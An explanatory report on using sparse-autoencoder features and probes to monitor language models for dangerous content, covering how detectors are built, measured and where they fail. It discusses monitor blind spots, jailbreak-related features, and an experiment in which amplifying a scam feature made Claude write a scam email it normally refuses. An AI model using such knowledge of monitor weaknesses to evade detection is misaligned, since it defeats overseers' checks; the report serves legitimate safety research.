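# Interpretable Features for Dangerous Content in Language Models, and the Limits of Monitoring with Them

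## What a feature is and how a monitor can read one

Feature-based monitoring detects the subject of a conversation from a language model's internal activity rather than from the wording of the text. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers, called features, correspond to subjects people can name, such as a famous bridge or an error in a computer program. If a company's engineers know the pattern for a dangerous subject, they can have a small program look for it while the model runs, to detect when a conversation turns to that subject.

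The method comes from interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and found millions of patterns, including some for dangerous and criminal content. They did not find all of the model's patterns, and turning a pattern into a working monitor takes further work.

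### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Halfway up the stack, the residual stream holds what the earlier layers have extracted about a token in its context.

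An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) points out that the model computes it the same way whether it is processing a user's prompt or generating an answer. A monitor can therefore score an answer token by token as the model produces it.

A typical coordinate of the vector responds to several unrelated things, so one can rarely find a coordinate that is large for, say, cookery and small for everything else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than the vector has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can give each concept one of these almost perpendicular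 directions, and the activation is then the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. Because the directions overlap slightly, a strong concept looks like a weak presence of its neighbours. This interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the case for superposition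 in large models is less direct.

In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count overlapping directions as superposition only if some procedure can recover the features' strengths to within a stated error. How well a reading succeeds depends on the procedure as well as the model, so a failed reading does not prove that the concept is absent.

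### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows a large model's concept directions in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. It has two halves. Take an activation x with n numbers. The encoder computes m strengths from it, with m much larger than n:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

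The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ sets low values to zero, and its simplest version, the ReLU, does this to every negative number. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength f_i(x) on each token, and the set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

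Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features, and none of them would have to be interpretable. The training text needs no labels, because the SAE learns to reconstruct the activation itself.

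Variants of the sparse autoencoder differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty counts the active features regardless of how strong they are.

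Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The remainder, x − x̂, is the SAE residual (distinct from the residual stream), and it can hold information that a monitor would need.

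A feature is an estimate of something the model represents. The loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, and a direction can lower the loss without matching any concept the model uses. Shi and colleagues therefore call the SAE's units "latents" and keep "feature" for what the model represents. Most of the literature on monitoring uses "feature" more loosely, for the SAE's unit, and so does this report.

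### A worked example in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues analyse three directions in a plane, 120° apart, an example simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and represents cookery by the direction (1, 0), football by (−0.5, 0.87) and tax by (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. Suppose also that an SAE has found exactly these directions, that its encoder and decoder use the same three vectors, and that all offsets are zero.

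A token about cookery alone, at strength 2, has the activation x = (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each of the three directions and gets 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the strengths are (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2, 0), and the SAE residual is zero. Three concepts therefore fit into two dimensions without loss, as long as only one appears at a time.

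A token from an article about what to eat at a match might have cookery at strength 2 and football at strength 1. Its activation is then (2, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder's products are 1.5 for cookery, 0 for football and −1.5 for tax, so the strengths are (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The SAE residual is (0, 0.87), whose squared length is a quarter of the activation's. The dictionary has a feature for football, but that feature's strength is zero because the interference from cookery, −1, cancels football's own contribution of +1. A different encoder could recover football here but would make other mistakes elsewhere. No method can recover the concepts when all three are equally strong, because their directions sum to (0, 0), which is also the activation for no concept at all.

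The penalty also introduces an error. Suppose λ is 0.2 in the earlier example of cookery alone. The loss is 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. If training lowers the encoder's offset for cookery to −0.1, the strength falls to 1.9 and the squared error rises to 0.01, but the loss drops to 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39. Training therefore tends to produce strengths that are slightly too low. A penalty based only on the number of active features, like the one He and colleagues use, avoids this because it is the same for strengths of 1.9 and 2.

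### Three detectors that read activations

There are three common ways to build a detector for a subject from a model's activations. A watch list is a set of hand-picked features, with an alarm when any of them exceeds a threshold. A classifier on features uses the strengths of all the features, with a weight for each learned from labelled examples. A linear probe also learns its weights from labelled examples, but applies them directly to the raw activation, so it doesn't need an SAE's dictionary.

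| Detector | Rule for one token | Labelled examples | Trained dictionary | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | alarm if f_i(x) > t_i for any listed feature i | a few, to set the thresholds t_i | needed | deciding what each feature means and which to list |
| Classifier on features | v · f(x) + c | needed | needed | labelling the examples |
| Linear probe | w · x + c | needed | not needed | labelling the examples |

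Linear probes are the oldest of these. Researchers first used them to find out what information a layer contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers later adapted them into safety monitors. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations. All three detectors need access to those activations, so in practice only the party running the model can use them. Text classifiers such as Llama Guard, by contrast, are separate models that read only the words of a prompt or an answer.

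A dictionary is harder to obtain. Training one is expensive, and each SAE learns from one site in one model. He et al. list several public suites, including Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, but these don't cover every model. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam email detectors on a range of models but found no public dictionary for the largest, Qwen3-32B.

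The dictionary's advantage is that it can be used without labelled examples. Someone who has never collected texts about football can search the dictionary for a football feature and add it to a watch list the same day. The other two detectors need examples, though perhaps only a few of the rare kind. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some of theirs on between one and ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. Their version of the classifier on features learned weights for only the 1,024 dictionary features whose average strength differed most between spam and ordinary email.

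A little algebra shows how the linear probe and the classifier on features are related. The activation equals its reconstruction plus the SAE residual, which we can write e. If d_i is the direction of feature i, the probe's score on a token is

w · x + c = Σ f_i(x) (w · d_i) + w · e + (w · b_dec + c)

The sum is a classifier on features with weights w · d_i, and the last bracket is a constant. The remaining term, w · e, depends on the SAE residual, which the classifier on features does not receive. In the example above, a football probe with w = (0, 1) and c = 0 gives 0 for cookery alone and 0.87 for cookery with football, and all of the 0.87 comes from the residual. A watch list containing the football feature raises no alarm on the second token. A trained classifier on features cannot distinguish that token from one about cookery alone at strength 1.5, because its input is (1.5, 0, 0) for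 both. The probe can also miss football, for example when football and tax are equally strong, because their second coordinates cancel and the score is 0.

A detector has to combine the strengths or scores from a prompt's many tokens into one verdict. Max-pooling keeps each feature's highest strength on any token, which suits a subject that comes up in a single sentence. Other detectors average over the prompt or use only the last token. The choice also affects false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe for harmful output that averages its score over a run of consecutive tokens, because otherwise one token with an unusually high activation could get a whole answer flagged.

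### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector has scored 10,000 conversations, that reviewers have read all of them, and that 100 are harmful. (The counts are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even with rates this good, more than half of the 189 alarms are false, because harmless conversations are much more common. With 10 harmful conversations instead of 100, the same rates would give about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones. Tests on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, which are common in research, measure both rates properly but don't show what share of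 alarms would be false when harmful cases are rare.

A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. The ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. But a threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm would catch only one of the three harmful cases. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%, is therefore more useful to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, and careful papers report it alongside the AUC.

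All of these numbers depend on the test data. Data are out-of-distribution for a detector if they differ from its training data, as real traffic tends to. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests detectors on such data by collecting 18 datasets, training a detector on all but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A detector that had learned only each dataset's formatting would label those prompts correctly, and an ordinary test, with examples from the same sources as the training data, would not reveal the problem.

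Tyagi and Heimersheim ran a smaller check of this sort, training detectors on email spam and testing them on both email and text messages. They compared two training sets, one with very few spam emails and all 1,750 ordinary ones, and the other with equal numbers of each. For their five best detectors, the additional ordinary emails raised the average AUC by 0.045 on email and by 0.012 on text messages. The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose by about 9 percentage points on email but fell by about 3 on text messages.

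## Finding features for criminal, dangerous and weapons-related content

Before anyone can monitor a feature, they have to find it among millions of others. Templeton and colleagues were the first to search for features this way in a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They published the results in May 2024 and released them again as a preprint in May 2026. The model is now old, but researchers still use versions of the same search methods on newer ones.

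### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The team trained their SAEs on the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the vectors inside a layer, so an SAE for it takes less compute to train. Every earlier layer has also added its output to the residual stream, so a concept that the model builds over several layers ends up in one place. If later layers also contribute to the concept, an SAE on the middle layer receives only part of it.

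The team calls the three dictionaries 1M, 4M and 34M, after their approximate numbers of features. A feature counts as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The 34M dictionary therefore has about 12 million live features, roughly four times as many as the 4M dictionary, although it has about eight times as many features in total.

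The training text resembled part of Claude's pretraining data. It contained no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant, although a monitor would have to read such conversations. The features still carry over to new kinds of input to some extent. For example, one that responds to discussion of backdoors in software also fires on pictures of hidden cameras.

### Searching with prompts

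The team mainly found features by writing a text about a concept and checking which features fired most strongly on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature in the 34M dictionary responds to that specific bridge. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

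Searching with a single prompt takes a minute and works well when one word or phrase expresses the concept. With longer texts and less concrete concepts, the features that activate most strongly often respond to punctuation, syntax or particular words. A news report about a drug-trafficking trial could easily turn up a feature for court reporting instead of drug trafficking.

To remove such confounds, the team used sets of prompts and kept only the features that fired on every prompt about the concept. They often added negative prompts on which the feature had to be inactive. Sometimes they had a Claude model write the prompts to get more variety.

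Suppose we want a feature for scam emails, and our prompts are a fake lottery prize, a fake invoice and a plea from a "stranded relative", with a genuine email from a bank as the negative. A feature for email greetings fires on all four, so the negative prompt eliminates it. A feature that fires only on the three scams survives. So does a feature for requests for money, unless the bank's email contains one, so the result depends on how well we chose the negative. The filter also favours broad features over narrow ones, because it requires a feature to fire on all three scam prompts. It would remove a feature that fires only on lottery scams, although that feature would be a sensible addition to a watch list.

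In one case Templeton and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing filter with a linear classifier, which they fitted to the feature strengths on a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples. They looked for the features that best separated the two groups and found one for security vulnerabilities in code. A classifier can find a feature that fires on most rather than all of the positive examples, but it needs labelled data.

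### Neighbours and attribution

A useful feature's neighbours are also worth checking. The team measured closeness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two feature directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away, and features for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye further still.

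Neighbouring features matter for a watch list because larger dictionaries tend to split a subject into more features. The 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven. If dangerous subjects split in the same way, a watch list with only the first feature found for a subject would cover only a fraction of it.

The method has to start from a known feature, though, so it cannot reveal a subject that lies far from all of them. Features that point in similar directions can also differ in how dangerous their subjects are. The team found that an immunology feature was surrounded by clusters for common illnesses, vaccines and, farther away, legal immunity. A search around a biological-weapons feature may well return features for ordinary public health.

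Prompts and neighbours both ignore whether a feature has any effect on what the model writes. Attribution estimates that effect. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the higher the logit, the more probable the token. The researcher picks an output token of interest and a baseline token to compare it with, and computes the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the gap between their logits changes with each coordinate of the activation x. For a feature with strength f_i(x) and direction d_i,

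attribution_i = f_i(x) × (d_i · g)

A feature with strength 10 whose direction barely affects the gap, say d_i · g = 0.01, gets an attribution of 0.1. A feature with strength 2 and d_i · g = 0.3 gets 0.6 and ranks above it. Attribution is a linear approximation to the effect of setting the feature to zero and running the model again. The exact experiment, called ablation, requires a separate run for every active feature at every token.

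The team tried this on the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", with "Sacramento" as the token of interest and "Albany" as the baseline. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect, but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength. Across this prompt and one other, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for feature strength.

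Two prompts are little evidence, and the paper calls the basketball example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, attribution sometimes surfaced features for trivia questions or for geography in general. On some other prompts, it found mostly features of the input's wording or of the coming output, and no informative intermediate features. Because of how the formula works, a feature can also track a subject perfectly and still get an attribution near zero if it makes no difference to the chosen token.

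### The dangerous-content features

Templeton and colleagues used these methods to find a feature related to biological weapons and one for scam emails, both in the 34M dictionary. When they set the scam feature to a high strength, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write.

The researchers gave the model a request for instructions to make an illegal drug, let its answer begin with "I", and used attribution to find which features contributed most to "cannot" as the next word. The top feature fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. So the largest contribution to this refusal, at this layer, came from a feature for harm in general, even though the 34M dictionary also has a feature for descriptions of drug-making. This result covers only one word in one refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model refuses requests about weapons or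 fraud in the same way.

The authors also published a longer list of features that may matter for safety. The table regroups the entries on dangerous and criminal content by subject, shortens their labels, and adds the vulnerable-code feature.

| Subject | 1M dictionary | 34M dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | people planning attacks; concern about the risk of attacks | bomb-making and terrorist tactics; terrorists or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction |
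| Drugs and conventional weapons | making weapons or drugs | making drugs; chemicals used in illegal manufacture; how easily people can obtain weapons |
| Biological weapons | biological weapons and warfare | the threat of biological weapons; bioterrorism; modified viruses; smallpox; release or misuse of biological agents |
| Chemical weapons | none listed | chemical warfare agents; toxic substances in general |
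| Nuclear weapons | steps in building a weapon | only together with other weapons, under terrorism |
| Fraud and computer crime | phishing and spoofing; the word "vulnerability"; vulnerable code | scam and spam emails; backdoors in code |
| Violence, hate and abuse | harm and abuse, including card theft and sexual exploitation of minors | violence and threats; slurs; racist claims about crime |
| Crime in general | criminal behaviour of various kinds | violence, illegality and other offensive or unethical content |

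The smaller dictionary has one feature for making weapons or drugs, while the larger one has a separate feature for each. The larger one also has near-duplicates, including two features whose labels describe viruses that people have made more dangerous. An engineer would probably want both on a watch list, since the labels don't show which texts activate one but not the other.

Coverage looks uneven. Of the 14 features listed under the heading for weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks, nine concern biological weapons or dangerous viruses, and only one is specifically about building a nuclear weapon. These numbers reflect where the researchers searched and what they chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how many such concepts the model has.

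Many of the labels describe talk about a danger rather than an attempt to cause it. Concern about terrorism is a normal subject for a newspaper, and smallpox for a history lesson. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that features often respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it, as the vulnerability feature does with essays about security and with insecure code. The paper presents this as grounds for optimism, because an SAE trained on discussions of a danger might also catch real instances. The same property would cause false alarms in a monitor meant to ignore the discussions.

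### Automated labels and what they leave open

Millions of features are too many to label by hand. In automated labelling, a language model receives passages on which a feature fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. Claude models wrote most of the labels in the published list, and the researchers wrote the rest. Automated labels made all four search methods faster, because researchers could quickly see what each candidate was probably about.

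One way to test a feature's description is to have a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature will fire on passages that weren't used to write the description. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Opus for 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons, the individual units of the model being studied. The features were clearly more interpretable on average. This is good evidence for dictionaries in general, but an average over random features doesn't show that any particular label on a watch list is accurate.

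The biological-weapons feature illustrates the difficulty because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text it is "related to the production of biological weapons", but in the longer list its label is "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". The sample passages beside that label read like general writing about the threat. In a monitor, a feature for production should fire when someone asks for help making a weapon but not during a policy debate, while a feature for discussion would fire during the debate too.

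A label is therefore a hypothesis about when the feature fires. The labelling model is given passages on which the feature fired, so its label doesn't account for passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature, which a monitor would miss. The passages that Templeton and colleagues used to interpret features came from public web text and research datasets without any chat conversations, so any claim about how a feature behaves on a user's request is an extrapolation.

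A short label also may not show which tokens a feature fires on most strongly. The California feature from the basketball example fires most strongly on the text after the word "California", not on the word itself. A detector that checked only the token naming the subject could miss such a feature's strongest activations.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* says that its search "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many are plausibly useful. It also does not treat a bioweapons feature as evidence that the model could help to build such a weapon. A model trained on a wide range of text will have read about terrorism, fraud and war, and representing a subject is different from being able to act on it. The questions the paper leaves for later work include which features are active during jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) and which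 must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on weapons of mass destruction.

### Harm and refusal features in open models

Anyone with enough computing power can now use public dictionaries to run similar searches on open models, whose weights are free to download. Gemma Scope 2, a recent addition listed by He and colleagues, covers Google's Gemma 3 models. Three studies from 2026 searched dictionaries for the Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen families to find features associated with refusals, with harmful or harmless answers, or with jailbreaks. None of them searched for features that represent a subject such as weapons.

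He and colleagues used a method similar to the single-prompt method on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They wrote one harmful request, about computer hacking, with a one-sentence refusal, and kept only the activations on the refusal's tokens. They looked for features that fired often and strongly on those tokens and chose one per model, in layer 18 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger.

A feature found in this way responds to refusal, whatever the request was about. Strengthening it in Qwen3-4B made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts in one test set, up from 3%. A monitor using this feature would mostly flag cases where the model was already refusing, and would probably miss the more serious cases where it complied.

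Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, searched every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. Their prompts came from a set of 7,745 potentially harmful questions about technology. Each model answered the questions, and a panel of language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was harmful. The authors then measured how much a feature's strength at the last token of the prompt revealed about the verdict on the answer. Their measure was mutual information, which for a strength s and a verdict y is

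MI(s, y) = Σ p(s, y) log [ p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of strength and verdict. Suppose half of the answers are harmful. If a feature fires on exactly the prompts that lead to them, its mutual information with the verdict is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If it fires equally often before harmful and harmless answers, the value is 0. Mutual information has no direction, so the authors also checked which kind of answer went with the higher average strength. For each layer and language they kept the five top features on the harmful side and the five top features on the harmless side.

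This procedure gives high scores to features that predict what the model is about to do, so it would miss many of the features in the Claude catalogue. All of the prompts are potentially harmful questions, so a feature for hazardous technology that fired equally on every prompt would score 0, however accurately it tracked the subject.

They also sit later in the model than the layer that Templeton and colleagues studied. Early layers had almost no signal in any of the three models. In Qwen and Gemma, the strongest layers for both kinds of feature were in the last third of the model for all eight languages. Llama had the same pattern in five languages, but in English, German and Vietnamese the strongest layer for one of the two kinds was in the middle third. A dictionary for one middle layer could therefore miss much of what these models compute about the answer they are about to give, though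 subject features may well be strongest in different layers.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, looked for features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request. They used four models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and 2,020 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was the bare request, and the other was the same request, word for word, inside a jailbreak. For each pair, they averaged each feature's strength over only the request's tokens in each prompt, then subtracted one average from the other. This refines the method of searching with negative prompts. Because the request is identical in both prompts, features for its wording or subject largely cancel out, leaving the influence of the surrounding text.

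Testing 65,000 features at the usual 5% level would produce about 3,250 false findings even if no feature had changed. The study therefore used a statistical correction that limits the share of false findings. It also dropped features that differed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflected the jailbreak templates. It ranked the rest by the median shift divided by its standard deviation, which favours a small, consistent change over a large, erratic one.

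He and colleagues fixed the number of features in advance at one per model, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar fixed it at five per layer and language, so their results cannot show whether a model has one "harm" feature or many. Assogba and colleagues varied the number and found that they often had to adjust tens to hundreds of features at once to make a model reliably resist jailbreaks. They suggest that earlier attempts to change refusals with SAEs did poorly partly because researchers picked a handful of features and trusted the automated labels too much.

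This evidence favours many features over one, but it measures how many features one has to change to alter an answer, and detecting a jailbreak might take fewer. Claude 3 Sonnet has a general harm feature and dozens of features for particular subjects, and a monitor could use either kind. In an open model, an engineer who needs to tell weapons from fraud would have to search a public dictionary by subject, using targeted prompts and carefully chosen negative examples, because a feature selected for refusals or jailbreaks was not chosen to make that distinction.

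## Checking that a feature means what its label says

Suppose an engineer wants to put a feature labelled "scam emails" on a watch list. The label could be misleading in several ways. The feature might fire on a lot of text unrelated to scams, or fail to fire on many scams. It might have no effect on what the model writes. Even a feature that tracks scams well might respond to the subject of scams, a user's wish to defraud someone, the model's help with the fraud, or its refusal to help, and an operator would want to treat these four cases differently.

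### Specificity

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, defines specificity as the chance that a concept is present when the feature fires. Machine-learning papers usually call this precision. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

Templeton and colleagues measured it by having Claude 3 Opus compare a feature's description with passages on which the feature had fired. Claude gave each activation a score from 0 to 3:

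| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | the description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token where the feature fired |
| 2 | it is loosely related to that token, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | it cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature |

Claude scored how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched that feature's description. The features respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. Strong activations all matched well, but the scores fell as the activations weakened. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

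The paper suggests several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how typical an example is. The SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere, or the description might be slightly wrong. An engineer can reasonably ignore activations below a threshold if strength reflects confidence, but doing so would only hide the mistake if the description is wrong.

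The team chose these four features because their meanings are straightforward. None of them concerns dangerous content, so an engineer would have to repeat the test on each feature for the watch list.

### Weak activations and the choice of threshold

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay whose author has worked on SAEs, objects to naming a feature after its strongest activations, because most activations are weak. According to the essay, Claude's scores show that the median activation of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The author estimates by eye from the paper's graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the activations, and compares using it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The essay also imagines an alarm that shuts down an AI system when a code-error feature fires too often. A low threshold would set off the alarm for many things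 other than code errors, while a high one would miss real errors.

A commenter replied that weak activations matter less, because removing them damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. They proposed weighting each activation by its strength when calculating how often a label fits. Templeton and colleagues similarly say that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. An evaluation in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread includes a score weighted by activation strength.

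The reply is a good one for researchers who want to explain what the model does. It helps the operator of a monitor less, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time whether or not the activation behind it affected the answer. To see what raising the threshold would cost, suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are scams and that the feature's strength runs from 0 to 10. (All the numbers are invented.)

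| Alarm if strength is above | Scams flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of alarms that are correct | Scams missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 910 | 9% | 10 |
| 2 | 75 | 225 | 25% | 25 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 50 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80 |

Both sides of the argument could be describing this feature, because most of its activations have nothing to do with scams, but its strong activations are nearly always correct. At a threshold high enough to make its alarms trustworthy, it misses half of the scams. No threshold can catch the ten scams on which the feature doesn't activate. A specificity test can't reveal them either, because it only includes passages where the feature activated.

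### Sensitivity

A feature's sensitivity is the chance that it fires when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues could not measure this at scale because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. They also suspected that many features represent something narrower than the sample passages suggest, so texts chosen to fit the description would often fail to activate them. They did one basic check with the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

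Two months later, a team at Anthropic tried filtering existing text instead of generating it. For each of the same four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The bridge came up too rarely to study. For the other three concepts, the team took highly rated snippets and found that in most of them the matching feature did not fire on any token. For example, the brain-sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage on why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, nor did the tourist-attractions feature in one about Angkor Wat.

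Some other features did better, such as one for the history of tourist attractions, which fired in every snippet rated at least 9 for that concept. But the feature that fired on the most brain-science snippets seems to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not they involve the brain. The team also found features that covered some of the gaps, such as one that tends to fire close to the word "brain", but they could not account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable features. They present the work as preliminary, but it is another reason to put several features for each subject on a watch list and to measure what the whole group still misses.

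Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it fired and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. Most of the features they tested, from an SAE with about a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B, scored well. But of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

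Low scores could have meant that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

These scores are much higher than the earlier result from Anthropic would suggest, probably because the tests measure different things. The filtering test used every text that fits a description, while Tian and colleagues used texts resembling those that already activate the feature. A feature can fire on every text of the kind it responds to and still miss most of what its label covers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that fail in this way. A public label described one feature as web development instructions,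 but texts written from that label did not activate it, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. The averages leave out rare features, those with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens of text, and a feature for biological weapons could easily be among them. They also leave out features that stopped firing when the researchers shortened these passages. Together, the two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries.

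Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested features' sensitivity, meaning how reliably they still activate when a text is paraphrased. They mainly studied GPT-2, a small and old model, with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each activation. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised k along with it, the sensitivity of common features, active at least half of the time, fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. For features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, it fell from 0.650 to 0.585. They then varied k and the dictionary's size separately and found that k was responsible. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rarer features' sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497 on average, while the dictionary's size made little difference.

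The paper attributes this to the cutoff between the features that an SAE keeps and those it discards. Rarer features often score just above the cutoff, so a small change of wording can push them below it. The active features closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Adding a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their close competitors raised the rarer features' sensitivity by about 9 percentage points.

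The two studies disagree about what lowers sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were less sensitive at a similar number of active features, and that allowing more active features raised sensitivity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, also found that more active features raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. The studies used different models and tests, and it is unclear which difference matters. An engineer therefore can't rely on a sensitivity figure from the literature and has to measure sensitivity for the features on the watch list. A feature for biological weapons would probably fire on far fewer than 0.5% of ordinary tokens, which would make it much rarer than even the "rare" features in GPT-2.

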